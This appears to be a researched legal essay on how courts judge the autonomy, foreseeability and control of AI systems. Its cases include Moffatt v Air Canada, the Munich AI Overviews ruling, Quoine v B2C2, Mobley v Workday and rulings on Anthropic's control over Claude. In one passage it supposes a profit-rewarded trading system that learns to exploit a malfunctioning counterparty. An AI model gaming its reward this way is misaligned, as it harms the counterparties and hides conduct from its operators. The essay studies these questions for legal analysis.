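# How courts and tribunals judge whether AI systems can be foreseen and controlled

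## What a court has to decide when an AI system causes harm

AI liability law determines who must pay, or change what they do, when an artificial intelligence system injures someone. Little of it is specific to AI. Most claims rest on tort law, which covers wrongs between people whether or not they have a contract, so judges have to describe AI systems using legal concepts much older than computers. They must decide whether the harm was foreseeable, who could control the system, and whether it acted on its own, and if so, whether that helps or hurts the company behind it. Courts and regulators in North America, Europe and Asia have begun to answer these questions, but there is still little material. The London barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court wrote in *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) that few cases had addressed the area so far.

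In an invented case, a hardware shop puts a chatbot on its website. A customer asks how to get mould off a bathroom wall, and the chatbot recommends mixing bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner, a mixture that gives off toxic gas. The customer follows the advice and ends up in hospital with damaged lungs. The company that trained the underlying language model is the developer. The shop, which used the model in its business, is the deployer, and the customer who typed the question is the user. The customer sues both companies.

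### How a trained model differs from a written program

Twenty years ago, a programmer would have written the shop's chatbot line by line, with instructions such as showing a particular paragraph if the customer types "mould". In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) compares such software to a vending machine, where inserting a coin and pressing a button produces a drink. If such a program recommends bleach and ammonia, somebody typed that recommendation, and an expert can find it in the code.

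A language model has no line of code that tells it what to say about bleach. It consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into probabilities for the next word. During training, a computer runs the model over enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The software then builds each answer word by word, usually with some deliberate randomness, so two customers who type the same question can get different advice. Most legal writing about AI uses "autonomy" to mean only that a system produces outputs nobody specified one by one, not that it has free will.

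Herbosch points out that any AI system will make errors if people use it often enough, and that each further gain in accuracy takes more data and time than the last. A wrong answer alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone was careless.

Some lawyers think the vocabulary used to describe AI is harmful. Kim (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* that words like "autonomous" and "unpredictable" make human control seem to vanish when it has only spread out among many people. On this view, an output comes from ordinary factors such as data, algorithms, software engineering and the setting in which the system runs, and the hard part is tracing harm back through everyone who contributed. The shop's chatbot fits that description fairly well, because there were at least six points at which people could have changed what the customer read.

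| Point of influence | What people do there | Who usually can |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Choose, clean and leave out text that the model learns from | Developer |
| Alignment training | Train the model further, often on ratings of its answers, so that it reliably does what the developer intends, including in situations nobody tested | Developer |
| System instructions | Write standing text that the model receives before each conversation, such as "never advise combining chemicals" | Mostly the deployer |
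| Filters | Run separate software that checks questions or answers and blocks some | Either |
| Monitoring | Read logs and complaints and look for failures | Either, each for the part it can see |
| Withdrawal | Switch off the chatbot, or retire the model | Deployer for the chatbot, developer for the model |

A developer's means of controlling an AI system differ a lot in strength. Alignment training changes how likely the model is to give various answers across all its uses, but it doesn't guarantee any particular answer. A crude filter that blocks any mention of bleach near ammonia also blocks the warning not to mix them. Withdrawing the system works but removes the whole product, and a developer that has let others download the weights cannot recall those copies.

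### The questions in the customer's case

An AI system has no legal personality, so a customer who gets false advice from a shop's chatbot cannot sue the chatbot. For some claims, especially those about false statements, the court must first decide whose act the advice was, which lawyers call attribution. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, addressed this question in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement from July 2026. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce expects courts to treat a chatbot's words as the shop's own if the shop presents it as speaking with the shop's authority. A clear label and a disclaimer make that less likely. The taskforce doubts that the chatbot's developer "makes a statement" to the customer.

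The shop will want to reply that no employee wrote the advice. California bars one version of that reply. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

The customer can also base a claim on the companies' conduct instead of the chatbot's words. Och observes in *Negligence & AI* that negligence cases over AI mostly concern human judgment in designing, selecting, deploying and monitoring the system. Under the American rule, as Herbosch describes it, a customer who sues in negligence must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. Other legal systems arrange these elements differently, but Kim expects the same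 basic issues to arise there.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people. The shop almost certainly owes one to its customers. California's general rule, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee restates it, makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Whether the developer owes a duty is harder to establish, partly because of foreseeability. The taskforce thinks a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show that the developer should have foreseen this one; the maker of a narrow tool, such as one that reads medical scans, is more exposed to such a claim. The taskforce also suggests that a company may more readily have assumed a duty if it has exercised control by sending out updates to fix safety problems. A&O Shearman thinks, rightly it seems, that companies still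 have stronger reasons to send updates than to stop for fear of assuming a duty, because withholding a fix could itself be a breach and makes injuries more likely.

Breach means falling short of the standard of care, the care a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have taken. Courts often decide this by weighing the burden of a precaution against the risk it would have reduced. The customer's lawyers would work through the table above, asking whether the shop wrote any instruction about chemicals or tested the chatbot on the products it sells, and whether the developer warned the shop that the model can generate false information. Herbosch identifies two duties that software developers typically owe, to build reliable software and to give adequate instructions for using it. The court considers only precautions the defendant could have taken, so a shop that cannot retrain the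 model is not careless for failing to retrain it. Och warns companies that claimants may cite their own safety policies as the standard they failed to meet.

Causation may be the customer's biggest problem. The court asks whether proper care would, more likely than not, have prevented the injury, but even a carefully trained model sometimes gives terrible advice. A&O Shearman reports two partial solutions from the taskforce. Experts can rerun the system with different inputs or safeguards and compare the results, and a judge can draw inferences against a defendant whose missing records caused the uncertainty.

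The harm must also have been foreseeable, and engineers and lawyers often misunderstand each other on this point. Engineers call a model unpredictable because nobody can know its exact output without running it. Lawyers call a harm unforeseeable when a reasonable person in the defendant's position would not have expected harm of that general kind. Nobody could have predicted the exact sentence about bleach and ammonia, but anyone who knew that language models hallucinate, or present false output as fact, could have expected a chatbot that discusses cleaning products to recommend something dangerous eventually. A program can also be predictable in the engineer's sense and still cause unforeseeable harm. An engineer could in principle compute everything a simple calendar program will do, yet a bug in it might injure somebody in a way no reasonable person would have expected.

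Herbosch holds that negligence requires only a foreseeable category of harm, though lawyers dispute how broadly to draw the category. An engineer's testimony that the output was unpredictable therefore does not settle whether the harm was legally foreseeable. Och lists hallucination, bias, misuse and overreliance among the risk categories that claimants can already cite as well known. Herbosch's confidence that the category of harm is foreseeable rests partly on treating current systems as tools for specific tasks, whose failures are easy to list. That premise is weaker for agents that do many kinds of work, and Herbosch accepts that greater autonomy could one day make even the category unpredictable.

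A court must also consider whether an intervening act, meaning a later act by someone else, cuts the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The customer's own mixing of the chemicals hardly qualifies, because customers can be expected to follow the advice they are given, although ignoring the warning on the bottle could reduce the damages. The result might differ if a prankster had tampered with the chatbot. In *Liability in the age of AI*, the law firm Enyo Law reads the taskforce's statement as generally sparing developers and deployers from liability for a bad actor's misuse, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. The developer might also blame the shop for deploying the model carelessly. Herbosch doubts that this will often succeed, because negligence that enables someone else's negligence can itself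 be a tort. Och expects American courts to disagree on this point.

Pinsent Masons, another law firm, takes the taskforce's statement to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously. A&O Shearman points to a different passage, in which the taskforce concedes that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at high levels of autonomy unless tort law develops. These can both be true, because when fewer humans are involved, there are fewer people to blame besides the developer, but it is also harder to show what the developer did wrong.

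The customer can also sue under product liability, which looks at the condition of the product. In the United States, according to Herbosch, the customer must show that the developer sold a product and that a defect already present when it left the developer's hands caused the damage. Whether a chatbot is a product is unsettled. Herbosch expects courts to decide that it is, but thinks the argument for calling it a service is strongest when the developer runs the system itself and charges for the outputs. This kind of claim is mostly unavailable in English law because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it is built into a physical product.

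American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, and liability for it is strict, so it does not depend on carelessness. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself. Some courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, which is close to a negligence test. A product can also be defective because it lacks adequate warnings. Herbosch proposes treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for it, but acknowledges that no established case law does so.

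The European Union has gone further by statute. Its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, even when it runs in the cloud, and treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Warnings do not cure a defect. Being able to send updates counts against a manufacturer because it keeps the manufacturer in control of the product. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also "should remain liable" for the resulting harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the customer need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer must then rebut it. The law firm Reed Smith notes in *EU Product Liability Directive* that the new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so they have no case law yet.

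The customer could still have difficulty under the directive, because it excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, and the shop's chatbot caused harm through words. A court could treat the chatbot as unsafe software or treat its answer as information, like a bad recipe, and it is not clear from the text which applies. The kind of loss also matters. If the chatbot had only misquoted a price, the customer would have lost only money, which product liability does not cover and negligence covers only sometimes.

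### How much each kind of decision settles

The developer may first ask the court to throw out the claim, through what American lawyers call a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the facts the customer alleges are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. A refusal to dismiss lets the customer continue with the claim but proves nothing about the chatbot. Appeal courts also issue preliminary rulings like this, which can seem more significant than they are. A&O Shearman cites *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the English Court of Appeal found it at least arguable that the developers of open-source software owed duties to cryptocurrency owners, leaving a trial to decide whether they did.

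The customer may want the chatbot taken offline before trial, which would require a temporary order called an interim injunction. The judge has to decide quickly and on partial evidence, weighing how strong the claim looks against the harm that an order or a delay would do. The judge may reach the opposite conclusion after hearing all the evidence.

Summary judgment is a decision without a trial, available when the parties have no real dispute about the facts that matter. When a judge grants it on the whole claim, they apply the law to those facts and end the case in that court, subject to appeal. A refusal usually means only that the judge found at least one issue that needs a trial.

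In the United States, a jury may hear the case. Its verdict settles the facts only between the parties, usually without reasons, and another jury could hear the same evidence and disagree. In common-law countries, an appeal ruling on a point of law also affects later cases, because lower courts must follow it unless a higher court overturns it. In Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and China, most appeal rulings do not formally bind judges in later cases, though lower courts usually follow the highest court.

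*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), one of the best-known chatbot rulings, came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles low-value disputes. Herbosch cites it for the point that a deployer must make sure its chatbot does not negligently mislead people. The ruling decided one passenger's claim and binds no other court, so its influence depends on whether other judges find the reasoning persuasive. The influence of the taskforce's statement also depends on persuasion, because no court issued it. But Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts and practitioners have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

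The shop may instead pay the customer to settle. A settlement is a contract that ends the claim without a court ruling, so the next injured customer has no precedent to rely on. The amount may reflect the shop's wish to avoid legal bills or bad publicity as much as the strength of the case.

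## Autonomy: whether the system's output counts as the company's own act

A company that blames its AI for a harm usually argues that, because the system chose the output and nobody at the company did, the company did not do what the claimant complains of. The hardware shop in the invented case could say that the chatbot composed the advice about bleach and ammonia, that no employee wrote or approved it, and that the shop itself therefore gave the customer no advice.

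For a language model, the first two steps are roughly true if "chose" means only that the software produced an output nobody had specified. The third step is doubtful because it assumes that a company acts only when one of its people picks the particular act. Courts have rejected the argument at different steps, and this matters for later cases because the reasoning that computers merely follow orders doesn't apply to a computer that does more than that.

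### The computer as an obedient tool

The Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered an early version of the argument in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), a case decided under Kansas insurance law. Alfred Bockhorst's car insurance had lapsed in August 1969 because he hadn't paid the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' cover and told State Farm's local agent what had happened. The agent forwarded the cheque to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. Staff there entered the payment into a computer, which automatically issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, before the accident.

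State Farm later refused to pay. Under Kansas law, a party waives a right only by giving it up intentionally and with full knowledge of the facts. State Farm said it had not done so, because the notice resulted from "the inexorable processes of a computer". The judges replied that if a computer "does not think like a man, it is man's fault", because it operates only on the information and directions that its human programmers supply.

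That reply denies the first step, since a machine that only follows directions has chosen nothing. But the judges could also rely on the conduct of State Farm's staff. State Farm conceded that the payment would never have been entered into the computer if the agent had reported the accident. Its claims adjuster and claims superintendent both knew about the accident before the notice went out on 10 October, yet the company did not tell Bockhorst that he had no cover until 18 November. The court attributed those employees' knowledge to the company and found in its staff the knowledge and intention that waiver requires, without having to look for them in the machine.

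The law professor Ryan Calo thinks this picture of machines is common among judges and out of date. *Robots in American Law* (Calo, 2016) reviews half a century of American cases involving robots and presents nine case studies. In some, courts had to fit robots into old categories, for instance by deciding whether a robot can "perform" under a tax on performance halls, or whether a salvage team "possesses" a shipwreck that only its unmanned submarine has visited. In others, the robot was a figure of speech. Calo told Popular Science, in *The Secret History Of American Robot Law*, that the traffic case *Frye v. Baskin* was the first in which a court described one person as another's robot and excused them for that reason, and that many courts have done the same since.

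The figure of speech works only if a robot has no will of its own, so that the blame passes to whoever gives the orders. Judges seem to understand a robot as "something without discretion", Calo said in a comment in Stanford CIS's *Legal Analysis Finds Judges Have No Idea What Robots Are*. Nine case studies can't show how common that view is, but *Bockhorst* fits it well. In Slate's *What the history of robotics law says about its future* (2016), Calo expected courts to have to decide whether anyone is responsible for robot behaviour that no one intended or foresaw, a question this view doesn't settle.

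### Answers in the company's name

The best-known chatbot ruling, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), does not address what the chatbot chose. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a reduced bereavement fare on the airline's website. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduced rate within a week and got no refund. An airline employee admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

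Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, interpreted this as suggesting "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Later accounts present Rivers's interpretation as the airline's own position. A BBC article does so, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI defences, quotes the article as its one example of a company trying to blame its AI.

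Rivers called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website, the airline was responsible for everything on that website, and it made no difference whether a static page or a chatbot supplied the information. This rejects the third step and does not address the first two. Even if the chatbot had chosen its words and nobody at Air Canada had, they appeared on the website the airline uses to speak to its customers. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish whether it was a language model or a script somebody had written, though the reasoning would cover both.

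Deciding whose words they were did not settle the case, because Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, which also requires a lack of reasonable care. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, reasoning that it hadn't explained why its webpage was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. Those are good reasons to think that Moffatt behaved sensibly, but they are little evidence of what the airline had or hadn't done to test the chatbot.

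The tribunal issued its final decision on 14 February 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without supplying a copy of them, so a better-prepared company might have come closer to winning. A false statement about a company's rules is also easier to attribute to the company than a new commitment. For example, a court in Hangzhou, China, held that a chatbot's promise did not bind its provider.

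Google had a much better argument than Air Canada when two publishing companies sued it in Munich, because German law already had a lenient rule for search engines. As Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, German courts treat a search engine that displays other people's pages as an indirect interferer, which is liable only once someone has notified it of an obvious infringement. A direct interferer is liable for the content as its own. The parties disputed which category applied to Google when it began to answer searches with AI Overviews, summaries that a generative model writes and that the page labels, in German, as an overview with AI. The judgment by Munich Regional Court I (2026) describes the feature as an addition to the ordinary list of results.

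In January 2026 someone searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for a scam. Google's overview began with "Yes", said the publisher was known for dubious business practices, and tied the publishers to companies that ran subscription traps. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site that reviewed the written reasons, the first source the overview cited was a law firm's article that never mentions the publishers. Their lawyer complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process the email and pointed to an online form, which the publishers then filled in. A search on 10 February still brought up a similar text. According to an English translation of the judgment by Munich Regional Court I, other searches in the meantime produced summaries that warned against this sort of confusion, which illustrates how little one answer from such a system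 helps to predict the next.

On 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26, the court held that the overviews were Google's own content, for three reasons. First, the system had summarised the results in its own words and under its own headings, rather than just displaying them, and had added advice on what readers should do. Second, and "above all", the overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. Third, the lenient rule would have left the publishers without a remedy. They couldn't sue the source websites, which had never made the claims, and if Google only had to remove obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a falsehood that takes some investigation to expose.

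The court accepted the first two steps of the autonomy defence almost entirely. The system had formulated a statement that no person had written, at Google or elsewhere. But search engines get a lenient rule because they pass on other people's words, and the more a system adds of its own, the less it is passing on. Google therefore lost that protection. The court held Google responsible for the false claims because they came from the overview itself, and because Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms.

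The second of the three grounds seems the strongest, because an overview that invents a fact can't be a display of someone else's content. The first ground alone would also make Google the author of faithful summaries, including those that repeat a newspaper's error. The third is a policy argument that is persuasive only when no source made the claim.

Google relied on a 2018 decision in which the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, spared search engines from checking content in advance, partly because people could not use the internet without search. The Munich judges answered that people can use the internet without AI Overviews, because lists of links already make the mass of information manageable. They added that Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. Google also argued that informed users know not to trust AI output blindly.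 The court applied a rule from German press law, under which a casual reader may take a self-contained statement at face value, and said the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

The lack of a human author also weakened Google's interest in free expression. The court classed the remark about dubious practices as an opinion, and German constitutional law protects opinions even when they are badly reasoned. The remark lost that protection mainly because it depended on the false connection with subscription traps. But the judges also gave Google's interest less weight because an algorithm had produced the remark and it expressed nobody's conviction.

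The judges left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained through two channels. They also rejected two of the publishers' claims, one of them about a sentence that appeared in neither overview. The ruling is a preliminary injunction, enforceable by fines of up to €250,000 per violation, and PPC Land reported in summer 2026 that it could still be appealed. The Federal Court of Justice will have a chance to consider the issue in any case, because the Higher Regional Court in Hamm allowed an appeal against its 12 May 2026 ruling on AI output under unfair-competition law.

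Vetrugno counts the Munich and Hamm rulings and two 2025 rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg as a convergence. That slightly overstates their agreement. The Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle, and the claimant lost because the overview was not false. In June, the law firm Grünecker still described an "emerging debate" in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), to which a Berlin court had added a ruling days after Munich's. Another firm, SKW Schwarz, finds that the Munich decision and a second German one take different approaches to the shared principle that a provider largely loses the privileges of a search engine or host once its AI's output is understood as its own statement.

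### Whose knowledge counts

Moffatt and the publishers only had to show whose statement it was. Many legal rules also depend on what a party knew or intended, as waiver did in *Bockhorst*, and autonomy makes those rules harder to apply. Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, gave this problem its fullest treatment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), where two computer programs had made contracts that no rational trader would have agreed to.

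Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making on it, which means placing a steady supply of offers to buy and sell so that customers always have someone to trade with. Quoine's program generated these offers from prices on other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped making offers. Over six days the list of open offers shrank until almost none were left.

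Quoine's platform used that same list to check whether customers who had borrowed cryptocurrency could still repay. Because the list had so few offers, the platform wrongly classed two customers as unable to repay and automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy ether, the currency they had borrowed, at the best price available. By then that price came from B2C2, another trading firm. B2C2's software normally set its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had worried that the program would fail if it found no offers, so he had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

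The programs made 13 trades at around 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would have sold for about 12 bitcoin at the earlier rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that lets a party out of a contract it made by mistake if the other side knew. Singapore law has two versions. The common-law version requires that the other side actually knew of the mistake and that the mistake concerned a term of the contract. The version in equity, a more flexible body of rules, applies even if the other side didn't know but a reasonable person would have, provided the other side also acted unconscionably. Both versions seem to assume that someone was paying attention when the parties made the contract, but in this case no one was.

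The judges had no difficulty treating the contracts as valid, although neither side knew that its software was making them. Both sides had chosen to trade through algorithms. The majority cited a 2007 English case in which an insurer had to honour policies that a program had issued without the insurer's knowledge. No human chose these trades, so the autonomy defence should have worked here if it were sound, but four of the five judges enforced them. The fifth wanted to release the losing side because of the mistake, but did not suggest that the programs had failed to make a contract.

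The question of knowledge was harder. The majority relied on a finding that both programs were deterministic, which it defined as always producing the same output from the same input. It reasoned that such a program does only what its programmer tells it to do, so a court can trace the output back to the programmer's state of mind. The majority therefore asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the fallback price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. It held that he need only have known of the type of mistake and did not have to foresee this particular one, because "programmers are not expected to be prophets".

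The majority found that Boonen had not known of the mistake in advance, because he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". The trial judge had accepted that the fallback price existed mostly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in freak conditions. Boonen had twice lowered it, from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and had never thought it likely that anyone would trade at that price. The majority also doubted that there was a relevant mistake at all. The borrowers wrongly believed that the exchange was working properly, which is a mistake about the circumstances of a contract and not about its terms.

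Jonathan Mance, formerly a judge of the English Court of Appeal, dissented. In his view the majority's test required almost impossible foresight from Boonen. Almost nobody can know in advance that every possible trade at a certain price will result from an error, but anyone who saw these trades would have realised at once that something had broken. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. Boonen had given the answer himself when he emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades in equity, since no third party had come to rely on them. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and traders who use them have not agreed to be bound by an obvious malfunction.

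The majority thought Mance's exception would let the losing side review a bargain that it had agreed to make without review. It treated Boonen's email as evidence of what he knew after the trades, when his knowledge no longer mattered. The majority's concern has some merit, because automated markets would work badly if courts regularly reopened trades that looked strange afterwards. But Mance's exception is narrow. It covers only errors that any trader would recognise immediately, not ordinary bad bargains.

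The majority's test depends on a person having written the rule. The judgment uses "deterministic" to mean both that the same input always gives the same output and that the program cannot develop its own responses to new conditions. A trained model can have the first property without the second. If an engineer switches off the deliberate randomness in a language model, it will in principle answer the same question the same way every time, yet nobody has written down what that answer should be. The output can be traced back to the people who chose the data and the training method, but they may never have thought about the situation. The trial judge had anticipated this problem and said that the law on knowledge would have to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". In a comment on that first ruling, the law firm Kingsley Napley also thought the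 case would have been much harder if B2C2's software had set its own price limits.

Suppose B2C2 had instead used a system that learned to trade by being rewarded for profit, and the system had learned to ask absurd prices whenever offers ran short, because a broken program on the other side sometimes accepts them. The system would be doing what a dishonest programmer might have written it to do, but Boonen would know nothing about it, so on the majority's main question B2C2 would keep the bitcoin. A firm could then benefit from not examining what its system had learned.

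Parts of the majority's test would still apply to trained systems. The majority counted the knowledge of whoever was running the algorithm as well as the programmer's, up to the moment of the contract. An operator who notices the behaviour in the logs and leaves the system on can't claim not to have known about it. Constructive knowledge would also help a claim against a firm that should have noticed, although the firm's conduct would have to be unconscionable as well. Mance's test needs no adjustment because it never depended on a programmer. It looks more workable for trained systems than the majority's test, but Mance was in dissent.

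### Software that makes decisions for someone else

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a pending American case about hiring software, the defendant is the company that supplied the system, not the businesses that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants through Workday's platform. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that every application failed, often within minutes. Mobley sued Workday for discrimination in February 2023.

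American discrimination law is mostly aimed at employers, but the statutes also cover "any agent" of an employer. In ordinary legal usage, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf and under the other's control. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California allowed part of the case to continue on the theory that Workday, the company rather than its software, was the employers' agent. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

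The discretion in Workday's software made the company a plausible agent, so the system's independence made its maker more likely to be liable, as in Munich. Lin wrote that the software was participating in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than implementing employers' criteria "in a rote way". She also saw nothing in the discrimination statutes that distinguishes delegating a task to an automated agent from delegating it to a live person. A supplier would probably not have been an agent if its software had only removed applicants without a driving licence because the employer required one.

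Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. These claims avoid the problem in *Quoine* because Mobley does not need to prove any intent behind his rejection, whether Workday's or its software's.

Workday could still cite its system's autonomy to dispute the element of control. An agent must be subject to the control of the party it acts for, but employers can neither inspect Workday's decision rules nor supervise them while they run. A vendor could therefore argue that it is an independent contractor and not an agent. Chang answers that the law requires only a right of control, which need not be exercised often, and that employers keep this right because they can switch off features, audit the results, overrule individual decisions or end the contract.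 A standard American restatement of agency law supports this, and under it a person can be an agent even if the other party has no right to control their professional judgment. Chang calls the arrangement "Functional Control Inversion" and says that it underlies Lin's reasoning, though Lin never used the term.

The right to end a contract is weak evidence of agency, since nearly every customer has it and most suppliers are not agents. The power to overrule individual rejections is better evidence. Chang distinguishes Workday from the supplier of a plain database by how much weight the software has in the decision, which seems closer to what persuaded Lin. The control that matters here is the employer's. How much control a developer keeps over its own model is a separate question, which American courts have considered in the rulings on Anthropic and its model Claude.

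Lin ruled only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim. In May 2025 she preliminarily certified a nationwide group of older applicants with age-discrimination claims. Workday says it processed about 1.1 billion applications during the period covered. The trade publication HR Dive reported that Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Lin refused to dismiss the age claims, and on 27 March Workday asked for permission to appeal before a final judgment. The law firm Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026) listed the case as pending in late April. Chang's essay, from September, still describes the agency theory as having survived a motion to dismiss.

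### California's ban on the defence

California barred the autonomy argument by statute, without waiting for its courts to address it. AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, anyone sued over AI they developed, modified or used cannot argue in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), published by the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

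This is aimed at the third step. The statute is consistent with the idea that AI systems act autonomously, and it defines artificial intelligence as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. State Farm's computer, which applied a fixed rule to whatever staff typed in, probably falls outside that definition. The ban also covers a developer, a business that adapts the developer's model and a shop that puts it on a website, so none of them can use the defence.

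It isn't clear that many companies had tried to avoid liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have attempted this defence. In June 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it. The committee's only example of an attempt was Air Canada, which is an airline, not an AI developer, and which by the tribunal's own account did not quite make the argument. The Organization for Social Media Safety, a sponsor of the California bill to bar the defence, wanted to rule it out early to avoid decades of litigation.

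The industry groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried instead that judges would read the bill as banning all evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or another party's fault. The committee thought the bill already allowed such evidence, but legislators amended it anyway. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, amendments on 2 September clarified which defences and evidence remain available. As enacted, the section allows evidence on all three points and any other affirmative defence. On fault, it refers to "any other person or entity". California juries can divide responsibility among several parties by percentage, but an AI system is not a person, and a court is unlikely to count it as an entity that can be at fault. A jury therefore probably could not assign it a share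 of the responsibility.

A company can therefore present as evidence the same facts that it cannot use as an excuse. If the hardware shop were in California, it could not defend itself by saying that the chatbot recommended bleach and ammonia of its own accord. But it could show the jury that it had tested the chatbot with thousands of questions about cleaning products without getting a dangerous answer, and argue that no reasonable shop would have expected one. It could also blame the developer for failing to warn it about a known weakness. The ban does not reduce the customer's burden of proof, as the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee.

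## Control by the developer: who can change what a model does

A company that can't blame its AI system for acting alone may still argue that it had no control over it. The developer of the model behind the hardware shop's chatbot could say that it delivered the finished model a year ago and hasn't been able to inspect or change that copy since. That may well be true, but the developer decided during training how readily the model would recommend mixing two cleaning products.

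Control means the ability to change, limit or stop what a system does, and a developer can have it in three ways. One is control by design, which the developer exercises before delivery by training the model to have certain tendencies, such as refusing certain requests. This control keeps working in copies the developer can no longer reach.

Control in operation means access to a running copy of the model, which a company needs to filter the model's answers, monitor it or switch it off. A developer has this control when it runs the model on its own servers, but usually not when it has given a copy to a customer.

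Control by contract consists of usage terms, which do not change the software. They work only if the customer obeys them or the developer discovers a violation and acts on it.

In 2026, two American courts considered whether Anthropic has the kind of control over its Claude models that makes it a danger to the US military. A trial judge in San Francisco decided in August that it does not, while an appeals court in Washington decided in September that the military could reasonably conclude that it does. The cases are about government purchasing, so neither is a precedent for the customer injured by the chatbot's advice, but both examine in detail what a developer can still do to a model after delivery.

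### How the Pentagon came to exclude Claude

The fullest account of the facts is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who is also the judge in the Workday case. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Defense Department (which the government now calls the Department of War) has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

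Lin describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude, which match the three kinds of control. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. The real-time safeguards hardly exist on Claude Gov, where a monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot affect the model, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

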